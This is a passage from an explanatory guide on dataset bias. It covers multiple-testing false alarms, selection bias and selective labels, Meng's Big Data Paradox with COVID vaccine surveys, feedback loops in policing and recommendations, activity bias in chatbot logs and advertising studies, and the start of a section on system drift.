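Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Some came from volunteers using free chatbots, some from paid workers, and some from people who chose to share their chats. Using only the users' messages, a model identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The researchers then compared pairs of collections, selecting conversations so that each pair matched in topic, purpose, length and type of follow-up. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and stayed between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two samples can therefore match on every share in the table from the third step above and still be quite different.

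The classifier test doesn't show which sample is closer to the truth. Torralba and Efros note that measuring a dataset's bias properly would mean comparing it with the real visual world, which would have to be represented by another dataset that might also be biased. The test also misses any fault that both samples share, as two years of the employer's hiring records would.

### False alarms and cases that never reached the file

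Suppose a developer compares 20 features across 10 hospitals, testing each hospital against the rest, for a total of 200 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. So even if no hospital differs from the rest, the developer should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms, and will probably be able to think of a plausible explanation for each.

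One remedy is a stricter threshold of 0.025% (5% divided by 200), which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but will miss real differences, especially in small groups. Another is to explore one half of the file and recheck the alarms on the other half, where only about one in twenty of the false ones should reappear. In the diabetes file, all of a patient's stays would have to go in the same half. Rechecking removes most flukes but not recording faults, which affect both halves.

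Very large files have the opposite problem, because almost any difference passes the test. With 50,000 stays in each of two groups and a readmission rate of around 11%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points passes. The developer has to ask whether a gap that size would matter to anyone.

These methods don't help with cases that nobody recorded. The Cerner database held about 5 million hospital admissions, and just under 10% were clearly documented as involving diabetes. Strack and colleagues call this an underestimate, partly because hospitals often leave diabetes off their discharge records. The missed patients may have had milder diabetes or come in with something more urgent, but the diabetes file can't show whether they did because it excludes stays without a diabetes code. Readmissions to other hospitals are also missing, although the readmission column looks complete. The ehrapy tutorial suggests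 linking hospital records to insurance claims to fill gaps, which might recover some of those readmissions, at least for patients whose insurer paid for both stays.

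## Selection bias: which cases and outcomes never reached the dataset

Selection bias can arise because a survey or service never reaches some people, or because some of those it reaches don't respond. It can also arise when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can see. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. A system may also choose which items to show or which places to visit, so that only those produce data. Training the system on those data creates a feedback loop.

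How much harm the gaps do depends on why the cases are missing. Data are *missing at random* if, among cases with the same recorded features, the missing values are the same on average as the present ones. The name is confusing because the gaps can follow a strong pattern, as long as the dataset records its cause. The medication counts in the diabetes example were missing at random because length of stay explained the gaps.

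Data are *missing not at random* if the missing values differ from the recorded ones even among cases whose other recorded features match. Suppose people with high incomes tend to skip a question about income. Even among people of the same age, job and postcode, those who skipped the question will earn more on average than those who answered it. An analyst can't tell from the file whether this has happened, because checking would require the missing values.

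### A survey of 250,000 people that is worth ten

In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) gives an exact formula for the gap between a sample's average and the population's average:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people recorded, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value of interest varies from person to person. *ρ* is the correlation across the whole population between that value and being recorded (1 for yes, 0 for no). In a random sample, *ρ* differs from zero only by chance and is tiny, around 1/√*N*.

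Suppose 250,000 of the 255 million adults in the US answer a survey about whether they have had a vaccine. Half of all adults have had it, so *σ* is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but the error is

0.01 × √((255,000,000 − 250,000)/250,000) × 0.5 ≈ 0.01 × 31.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. The survey would put vaccination at 66% instead of 50%. The correlation is low mainly because hardly anyone takes part. In this example, about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answered, compared with 7 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults, so vaccinated people were nearly twice as likely to answer.

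The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would typically be this far off:

*n*eff = *n*/(*N* − *n*) × 1/*ρ*² ≈ (1/1,019) × 10,000 ≈ 10

Collecting more answers of the same kind improves the estimate very slowly. If the correlation stayed at 0.01, the survey would need 51 million answers to reduce the error to one percentage point. A random sample of 2,500 people typically has an error of that size.

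Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares the trustworthiness of a survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate and a self-reported administrative dataset that covers 80%. The square-root term is about 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the administrative data, so the administrative data are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. Most click logs and customer files cover far less than 80% of the people their owners are interested in.

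As a biased sample grows, its margin of error shrinks around the wrong answer, as it did with the bank's file. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, shows that if the correlation and the fraction of the population sampled stay the same, the distance between estimate and truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of *n*. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. In his own example, survey data on the 2016 US election were only as informative as a random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

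### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers usually can't calculate *ρ*, because that requires the true average. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys from January to May 2021.

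| Survey | Answers | Recruitment | Overestimate in mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations in the news feeds of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households with contact details on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by post from random addresses, with tablets and internet access for people who had none | 4.2 points |

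The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while Delphi–Facebook had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April. The big surveys also exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few percentage points in January.

Late reports could raise the CDC's initial count for a given day by about 5%. Even allowing for a 5% error in either direction, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was still 14 to 20 points too high. Axios–Ipsos also worded its question differently, which may explain some of its greater accuracy. A small sample didn't guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure.

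All three surveys gave more weight to answers from people in underrepresented groups. Delphi–Facebook weighted for age and gender but not for education. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of its weighted sample. This group was less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Household Pulse weighted for education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. The people it missed must have differed from the people it reached in some other way, perhaps in their politics or in how rural their area was.

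Bradley and colleagues also tried weighting one round of Axios–Ipsos by age and gender alone, as Delphi–Facebook did. Its overestimate rose by 1 point, to 2 points, when Delphi–Facebook's was 11. So the recruitment seems to have mattered more than the weighting. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples that weren't drawn at random, describes data quality as the only part of Meng's formula that an analyst can control. That is a slight exaggeration, because a survey's organisers can pay for more answers, but the vaccine surveys show how little more answers can improve accuracy.

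### Outcomes known only for approved cases

With selective labels, the dataset contains the features of every case but lacks some of the outcomes. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 36 of those borrowers (6%) default. If 20% of the 400 rejected applicants (80 people) would also have defaulted, the default rate across all applicants would be 116 in 1,000, or 11.6%, almost twice the recorded rate.

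The lender doesn't know the 20% figure. From the records alone, it can conclude only that the true default rate is between 3.6%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 43.6%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption, usually that the outcomes are missing at random.

Suppose the file also contains credit scores:

| | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among the approved | Weight |
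|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 450 (90%) | 9 (2%) | 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11 |
| Low score | 500 | 150 (30%) | 27 (18%) | 1/0.30 ≈ 3.33 |

An analyst can weight each borrower by one divided by their chance of approval. Each approved low-score borrower then represents 3.33 low-score applicants. The weighted number of defaults is 9 × 1.11 + 27 × 3.33, or about 100, which gives a default rate of 10%.

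That is much closer to 11.6% than the original 6% was. It is still too low because reweighting can correct only for recorded reasons, and the loan officers also rejected people for reasons they didn't record, such as a worrying answer in an interview.

Reweighting also fails if some applicants had no chance of approval. If the lender had turned down everyone with a low score, there would be no low-score borrowers to reweight. Very small chances are almost as bad. A borrower who had a 1% chance of approval gets a weight of 100, so in a file of 1,000 applicants, that one person's default would raise the estimated default rate by ten percentage points.

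*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates lending with a strict cut-off and tests a "doubly robust" estimator, a standard method that combines reweighting with predicted outcomes. The estimator's results became very inaccurate over repeated rounds of training, probably because applicants below the cut-off had no chance of approval.

Selective labels can also make a biased lender look fair. A common fairness measure compares approval rates between groups, counting only applicants who would repay. If the data includes only approved applicants, that rate is 100% in both groups, however many good applicants from one group the lender turned away. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap on this measure is always zero among accepted cases.

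Courts face the same difficulty because they learn whether defendants would miss their trial or reoffend before it only if a judge releases them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) note in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and that a figure calculated only from observed outcomes may overstate a system's accuracy.

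### Estimating a model's errors at a new hospital

In medicine, selective labels often occur alongside a second problem: developers build a model at one hospital and doctors use it at another. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate how large the model's errors will be at the second hospital before anyone uses it there. The method requires patient features from both hospitals, but outcomes only for the patients whom doctors at the first hospital chose to test.

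The basic idea is to reweight twice. Each tested patient at the old hospital gets a weight of

(how common such patients are at the new hospital / how common they are at the old one) × 1/(the chance that such a patient got the test)

The average of the model's weighted errors then estimates its average error at the new hospital. Ulichney and Coston improve on this by also training another model to predict the size of the error from a patient's features. Combining the weighting with these predictions makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either.

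The method relies on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Selection on observables | Among patients with the same recorded features, whether a doctor ordered the test is unrelated to the outcome. |
| Covariate shift only | The hospitals may have different mixes of patients, but patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome at both. |
| Positivity | Every kind of patient at the old hospital had some chance of getting the test. |
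| Overlap | No kind of patient is enormously more common at the new hospital than at the old one. |

Selection on observables is another name for missing at random. A developer can't test it directly from the data, because that would require the outcomes of untested patients. They can't directly test the covariate-shift assumption either, because nobody has outcomes from the new hospital. They can partly check positivity by looking for kinds of patients who never got the test. They can also check overlap by comparing features from the two hospitals, perhaps with the classifier test described earlier.

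Ulichney and Coston tried the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive care admissions. They trained a model at a hospital with a fairly typical mix of patients and estimated its errors at three others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, another had more Caucasian patients, and the third had older patients and more patients of unknown or "other" ethnicity.

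In one experiment, the researchers used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and the testing decisions, so they knew the right answers. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for selective labels, or only for differences in the mix of patients, could be very inaccurate. At the hospital with older patients, though, the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest overall error.

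The researchers then used real outcomes from four laboratory measures, including BNP, a blood marker of heart strain. The unadjusted error from the old hospital was significantly lower than their estimate for BNP at two of the three new hospitals, and for low blood oxygen at one. A developer relying on the unadjusted figures would therefore have expected the model to perform better there. But nobody knows the outcomes for patients who didn't get the tests, so this experiment can't show which estimate was right.

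The researchers also deliberately broke each assumption in simulated data. When an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and who got a label, every method, including their own, became more biased as the factor grew stronger. This is a realistic worry in intensive care, where doctors may order more tests for patients who look worse, even if nothing in the record explains why.

### Systems that choose what gets recorded

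Police forces have used software to decide where to send patrols, based on past crime records. Officers then add the crimes they discover on those patrols to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn, an imaginary container of coloured balls.

Suppose the urn has red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, a police force draws a ball to decide where to send its one officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely. The records grow only for the area the officer visits.

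If the two areas have the same crime rate, it can't be inferred from the mix of balls. When the process starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so area A might end up with 20% of them or 90%. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime on a visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B, area B eventually gets all the patrols, even though its fair share, in proportion to crime, would be 52.4%.

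Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share in the simulation rose towards 100%.

This result depends heavily on the officer being the only source of data. Residents also report crimes, even where no officer is present. If reports get the same weight as discoveries, area B gets 53.6% of patrols under the paper's formula in the 10% and 11% example, which is close to its fair share. In the Oakland simulations, reports reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. Both results optimistically assume that people in every area report crime at the rate it really happens.

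Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that works like reweighting. If the police go to area A 90% of the time, the repair discards records of 90% of the crimes they discover there, but only 10% of those in area B. With this change, the simulated patrols settled near the right shares. The repair also helped in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the program's predictions remained noisy. The repair corrects for how often officers visit an area, but it may not work if they overlook more crime in one place than in another.

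Lending can produce a similar loop. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo construct an extreme case in which every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% who have a particular feature. All the accepted applicants repay, so retraining on them strengthens the rule. The new data contain no evidence that the other 90% would have repaid too. In their larger, 400-round simulation, a method that also reused data from earlier rounds performed almost the same as training on the latest accepted applicants alone.

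### Clicks, shelves and unread ebooks

Recommendation systems choose what people see, so their logs are full of selection bias. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, distinguish two forms that are easy to confuse. *Exposure bias* occurs when items get no clicks because nobody saw them, as with the job-site listings. *Position bias* is the extra attention that items near the top of a list get, regardless of relevance.

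Even two items that the system shows equally often, in the same position, may not have had an equal chance of being chosen. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, point out that a user's choice also depends on what else is on the screen. In their worked example, a user offered two items chooses the weaker one 11.9% of the time. Adding a third item that is better than the weaker one cuts this to 9.0% under one standard model of how people choose, and to 5.3% under another, although the user's opinion of the weaker item hasn't changed. An analyst therefore needs a record of everything on the screen, as well as what the user clicked.

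Libraries have the same problem with ebooks. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias, 2026) reviews studies of how often people use them. At Hacettepe University in Turkey, readers had access to 35,624 titles before the library decided which to buy, and 33,162 of them (93%) had no recorded use. A lack of recorded use shows that readers didn't want a book only if they noticed it and passed it over. It could also mean that the catalogue never displayed the book, that nobody noticed it there, or that people read it through a channel the library doesn't measure.

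There is good evidence that shelf position affects how often printed books are used. In a study of about 21,000 printed books, those at eye level were used inside the library about 2.3 times as often as those on the bottom shelf. This may not apply to ebooks, which aren't shelved.

The obvious remedy is to log *impressions*, the times the system displays an item. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias found no standard library measure that records them. An impression log would separate books the system never displayed from those it displayed that got no response. It wouldn't show whether anyone noticed the displayed books, since a book can appear at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolls down.

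### Four checks and what they cost

The easiest check is to list the stages between the target population and the file, and count the cases that remain at each one. The Household Pulse starts with 255 million adults in 144 million households. The Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for about 81% of the households and invited a sample of about a million, of which roughly 75,000 answered. For a loan file, the stages might be people who wanted a loan, people who applied, people the lender approved, and people whose loans have run long enough for the outcome to be known.

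This usually takes a few days of asking around. At each stage, the developer should ask who dropped out and whether their outcomes would have been different. The earliest stage may be the most important, but it often has no count because nobody keeps a list of people who never applied. Bradley and colleagues argue that the damage is usually greatest at the first stage where a sample stops being representative, because the population is largest there.

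The next check is to compare the file with an external benchmark. A benchmark for the outcome is far more useful than one for age or race. The Household Pulse matched the population on education, but its vaccination estimate was still wrong. The comparison is quick, but a trustworthy figure may be expensive to obtain or may not exist. Matching a benchmark on one outcome also proves little about the rest of the file. Since June 2021, one survey has weighted its COVID-19 answers to match the CDC's vaccination figure. Its error on vaccination is therefore zero by design, but its other answers could still be biased.

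If outcomes depend on an earlier decision, a developer can compare cases handled by lenient and strict decision-makers, an existing approach that Ulichney and Coston mention but don't use. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applications were divided at random between two loan officers:

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 250 | 350 |
| Defaults | 10 | 26 |

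The lenient officer approved 100 more people and had 16 more defaults. This suggests that about 16% of the applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve go on to default. The overall default rate is only 6%, so the approved loans are a poor guide to the rejected ones.

The comparison is easy to make if the file records who made each decision, but it needs a lot of data. With numbers this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 4% to 28%, rather than 16%. The comparison also assumes that the officers received similar applicants, and that the lenient one would have approved everyone the strict one did. If the difficult applications all went to a senior officer, the comparison would be misleading. It also provides no information about applicants whom both officers would reject.

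The most informative check is to admit or show a small random share of the cases the system would normally leave out. A lender that rejects 40,000 people a year could approve 1% of them at random. If 20% of those 400 people defaulted, the lender could estimate the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 4 percentage points.

In exchange, the lender would have to absorb the losses on about 80 bad loans, minus the interest from the 320 good ones. The borrowers who defaulted would be harmed too. A website can do the same with much smaller losses by filling one slot on the page with a random item, which loses it a few clicks. A hospital could test some extra patients if the test is safe, but few people would want a court to release defendants at random.

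Approving a random 1% of rejected applicants also makes reweighting possible even if nobody recorded why the loan officers rejected people, since chance alone decided which of them got a loan. The lender has to mark which loans were part of the experiment. It can then count each ordinary borrower once and each randomly approved borrower 100 times, since each represents 100 rejected applicants.

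## Activity bias: when a few active people supply most of the records

A dataset can include everyone it should and still contain far more about some people than others. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates uses "activity bias" for the way a small share of users creates most of the content on the web. These heavy users distort averages. Some economists who study advertising use the term for people's tendency to do many things online on the same days. This makes unrelated actions look linked, which distorts conclusions about cause and effect, such as whether an advertisement worked.

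### Who wrote half of it

In *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015) ranked the users of several sites by how much they had written and counted how many of the most active users produced half the content.

| Dataset | Period | People behind half the content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts, New Orleans network | 2006–2008 | 7% of users who posted |
| Twitter | March–May 2009 | 2.4% of users who tweeted |
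| Amazon film reviews | 1997–2012 | 4% of reviewers |
| English Wikipedia, new articles | Up to early 2014 | 2,005 people, under 0.01% of registered editors |

These figures are old and hard to compare because the Wikipedia percentage is out of everyone who had registered as an editor, while the others are out of only the people who posted something. Out of all 42 million Twitter accounts, the people who wrote half the tweets would be 0.7% instead of 2.4%.

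The share also depends on the length of the period. In one week of May 2009, 5.8% of active Twitter users wrote half the tweets, more than twice the three-month share. But the number of people who wrote half the tweets was similar, at 231,620 for the week and 294,230 for the three months. Three times as many people tweeted at all over the longer period, which included more people who tweet once or twice.

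Recent datasets vary widely in how much of their content comes from a few active people. Community Notes, which lets X users add context to other people's posts, resembles the older sites. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the top 7.5% of authors have written half of the helpful notes since 2024.

Chatbot logs can be more lopsided. WildChat is a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and users of a free website who agreed to have them published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined 573,453 of its English conversations and found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user asked for versions of the same time-travel story more than 30 times.

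By contrast, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counts 89,346 people who posted on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, with an average of 1.53 posts each. Only 32 of them posted more than 50 times.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines a social network whose members were all AI agents, programs that post and reply on their own. Over 23 days, the most active 1% of the 47,379 agents produced 76% of the posts and comments, the highest concentration among these recent examples.

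Developers also use people's votes about which of two outputs is better to train and rank AI models. Developers who hire the voters can keep the number of votes per person fairly even. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that its 3,603 paid annotators held a median of 26 conversations each, and none held more than 249.

Open voting sites have less control over how much each person contributes. 3D Arena, where visitors compare AI-generated 3D objects, had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users by May 2025. Only 3.7% of users had voted more than 50 times, which *3D Arena* (2025) treats as a sign of broad participation. But this percentage doesn't show what share of the votes those users cast. The published figures are consistent with either an eighth or almost two-thirds.

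### Counting reviews or counting reviewers

Suppose a shop's website has 10,000 reviews by 1,000 users:

| | Heavy reviewers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 960 |
| Reviews | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reviews per person | 125 | About 5.2 |
| Positive reviews | 90% | 60% |

Counted by review, the positive share is

(0.90 × 5,000 + 0.60 × 5,000)/10,000 = 75%

Counted by user, with each person's reviews averaged first, it is

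(0.90 × 40 + 0.60 × 960)/1,000 = 61.2%

Both figures are correct. Someone who opens a review at random has a 75% chance of finding a positive one. The 61.2% figure is a better guide to what reviewers think, though it still leaves out customers who never write reviews.

The *effective number of contributors* shows how uneven the contributions are. If *w* is the number of records from each person, it is

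(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = 10,000²/(40 × 125² + 960 × 5.21²) ≈ 154

The effective number would be 1,000 if everyone had written ten reviews, and 1 if one person had written them all. On the AI agents' network, it would be at most about 820, even if the top 1% of agents were all equally active.

The formula is mainly useful for margins of error. If each reviewer always gave the same verdict, the 75% would be about as uncertain as a result from 154 people with one vote each, which is roughly 7 percentage points either way. Treating the 10,000 reviews as separate opinions would give a margin of less than 1 point. Real reviewers like some products and dislike others, so the right margin is somewhere in between.

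Unlike Meng's effective sample size, this number doesn't reflect who chose to contribute. It also doesn't measure the gap between 75% and 61.2%, which would be as wide on a site with a million users who had the same habits.

### Advertisements that seemed to double searches

The other meaning of activity bias comes from *Here, there, and everywhere* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2011). People have to be online to see an online advertisement, and those who are active online on a given day tend to do more of everything that day, including searching, buying and signing up for things.

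Suppose a woman has one busy day online in every five. On a busy day, she has a 50% chance of seeing a certain car-hire advertisement and a 20% chance of searching for car hire. On a quiet day, the chances are 5% and 2%. The advertisement has no effect on her. Over 1,000 days, she sees it on 140 days and searches for car hire on about 15% of them, compared with 4% of the other days. The advertisement appears to have more than tripled her searches. Comparing her with herself doesn't solve the problem, because the days when she sees the advertisement are more likely to be busy ones.

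*Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) revisits three experiments in which the researchers found this pattern. In one, a national brand advertised on Yahoo's website for a day. Searches related to the brand roughly doubled that day among people who saw the advertisement, but they rose almost as much in a randomly chosen control group that saw an unrelated advertisement. The brand's advertisement itself increased searches by 5.1%.

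In another experiment, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They showed some of them a video promoting Yahoo and others a political advertisement. Visits to Yahoo's sites jumped that day in both groups, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The last experiment involved an online broker that advertised on Yahoo Finance. Even people who saw an irrelevant advertisement were much more likely to sign up with the broker that day than on other days.

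The error can also make an advertisement look worse than it is. Lewis and Reiley ran an experiment with about 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer. Customers in the advertising group bought nearly 5% more than those in the control group, although even with so many people this could have been chance. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared customers who had seen the advertisements with customers who happened not to. The estimated effect became negative and three times as large in size. Heavy users of Yahoo tended to buy less from this retailer, whether or not they saw the advertisements.

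Even detailed data about each user may not make up for the lack of a random control group. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook hid the campaign from a random control group, whose members saw whichever advertisement would otherwise have come next. The paper compared the results with estimates from methods that don't use a random control group, such as matching people who saw the campaign with similar people who didn't. Despite extensive data on people's characteristics and behaviour, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all the methods in half of the experiments. Most of the errors were overestimates.

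Gordon and colleagues name activity bias as one of three causes of the error. Facebook also aims ads at people it expects to respond, and the auction for ad space affects who sees them, so activity bias probably explains only part of the error.

The job site's owners could make the same mistake. Users might apply for more jobs on days when they read its interview tips simply because those are the days they are job-hunting. A model could reasonably use a visit to the tips page to predict an application, but the owners would be wrong to conclude that showing the tips to everyone would produce more applications.

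### Checking a log for heavy users and software

A developer can start by ranking users from most to least active and plotting the running share of records. In the review example, the line reaches 50% after 40 people. The same plot for days would show whether a few days, such as those around a sale or a news story, account for much of the file.

The plot is reliable only if each identifier belongs to one person, and often it doesn't. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their internet address. Someone who chats at home and in a library counts as two users, while everyone in that library may count as one. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same region that had sent very similar requests, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

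In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a larger version of WildChat and removed addresses that several people seemed to share, including any with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of about 1.8 million addresses, but roughly a fifth of the conversations. Some of those addresses may have belonged to a single very heavy user, since this filter can't distinguish one from a group sharing an address.

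The next check is to compare heavy and light users, since concentration matters much less if they behave alike. Hicke and Tomlinson did this for about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people who used it on ten days or fewer over six months, and 8.9% among those who used it on at least 26 days. Travel made up 3.2% of the light users' conversations and 1.2% of the heavy users'. The two groups already differed when they started using Copilot, so practice doesn't explain the gap.

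WildChat's mix of tasks was closer to that of Copilot's heavy users. Even among WildChat's light users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming. The site seems to have attracted unusual people, so giving every WildChat user equal weight would not make the data representative of Copilot users.

A developer can also recalculate the result counting each person only once. Fiction made up 34% of the English WildChat conversations, but when Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, its share fell to 7.1%. Using the original figure to describe what a typical user wants would greatly overstate the interest in fiction.

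Removing the most active people sometimes barely changes the result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that for the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month in 2023 and 2024. The most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of the votes, but without their votes the share still rose by 1.65 points a month.

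The concentration is therefore harmless for this trend, but it may not be for other uses of the votes. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters. Rankings can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to heavy users. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few of the most influential votes can change which model comes first.

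Giving each user one vote also assumes that the users are people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts 2.6 million users in the larger WildChat, nearly 95% of whom had a single conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in both conversations and addresses, and traced them to requests that followed identical templates, as if software had sent them. They classed a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters, and 39% of the dataset met that definition. Some of the one-conversation users may therefore be a few programs that kept changing address, and each address would get its own vote.

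The template test can also flag real people. The second most common template asks the chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. It was the only one of the top ten that didn't arrive in intense bursts after September 2024, so perhaps many people had copied a popular prompt. Checking timing as well as text is useful because people need to sleep, so they can't stay active around the clock. Fake reviews by paid writers are harder to spot, because each one can be different and the writers work the hours a person normally would.

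The best way to check whether one action caused another is to use a randomly chosen control group observed on the same days. Without an experiment, a developer can look for an effect that shouldn't exist. Lewis and colleagues suggest testing whether advertisements for a film appear to increase searches for car rental. If they do, a likely explanation is that people saw the advertisements on days when they were more active online. The researchers also suggest comparing people who saw a Netflix advertisement on a newspaper's website with people who saw a Toyota advertisement there the day before, counting how many in each group subscribed to Netflix on the day they saw the advertisement. This comparison can still mislead if Netflix aimed its advertisement at people who were already about to subscribe.

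### When concentration helps, and what a cap throws away

A few very active people can be good for a project. The 2,005 people who started half of English Wikipedia's articles gave later editors something to correct and extend. Readers mainly need an article to be accurate, which doesn't require its author to be typical. (The choice of topics is a different matter, since it probably reflects what those 2,005 people cared about.)

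Heavy users can also supply much of the useful material. On Amazon, 2.5% of reviewers wrote half of the reviews that at least one reader marked as helpful, and all of them were among the 4% who wrote half of all reviews. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that quality was only weakly related to activity, so these people produced more helpful reviews mostly by writing more reviews. A developer collecting helpful reviews would still lose many of them by removing the heaviest reviewers.

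A gentler remedy is to cap the number of records per person. If the shop in the earlier example kept at most ten reviews per person, the positive share would fall from 75% to 62.2%, close to the per-user figure. The effective number of contributors would rise from 154 to about 970. But the shop would discard 4,600 reviews, almost half the file. If only the heavy reviewers had reviewed the more obscure products, a model trained on the remaining reviews would have little data about those products.

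Reweighting keeps every review but divides each one's weight by the number of reviews its author wrote. The positive share is then exactly 61.2%. However, one careless review now has as much influence as 125 careful ones by somebody else, and fake accounts have more effect. If a seller opens 100 fake accounts and posts one positive review from each, the positive share rises from 75% to 75.2% when counted by review, but from 61.2% to 64.7% when counted by user. Developers should therefore look for fake accounts before they reweight.

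Whether to reweight depends on the target population. A company that wants its chatbot to work well for most customers should give each customer equal weight. If it is deciding how many servers to buy, it should give each conversation equal weight and keep the heavy users in, because they will probably send many of next year's requests too. In the Facebook data, 906 people wrote half of the first year's posts, and 653 of them were still in the most active group when the data covered three years.

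## System drift: when the system that records the data changes

Many datasets cover several years, during which engineers update the software, hospitals redesign their forms and companies rewrite their rules. A chart of the data can then jump because of a software release, even if nothing else changed that day. In *Drifting*, a section of the book *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik quotes a rule from another sociologist, Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure". People who work with click logs or hospital records can rarely follow that rule, because somebody else controls the measure and changes it for other reasons.

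Salganik separates three kinds of drift. *Population drift* is a change in who uses a system. During the 2012 US presidential election, the share of political tweets that women wrote varied from day to day, so an apparent change of mood on Twitter might only have been a change in who was tweeting. *Behavioural drift* is a change in how people use a system, such as continuing a discussion without its hashtag. The researcher Zeynep Tufekci noticed this during the 2013 Occupy Gezi protests in Turkey because she was watching them in person as well as online. *System drift* is a change in the system itself. Facebook has raised the limit on the length of status updates, so a study of how much people write there over the years would partly measure changes in the limit.

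### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers classify changes by what happened to the data instead of by the cause. Let *X* be the features, *Y* the label, and P(*Y* | *X*) the chance of each outcome for cases with given features. With 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use these definitions:

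covariate shift: P₀(*X*) ≠ P₁(*X*), but P₀(*Y* | *X*) = P₁(*Y* | *X*)

label shift: P₀(*Y*) ≠ P₁(*Y*), but P₀(*X* | *Y*) = P₁(*X* | *Y*)

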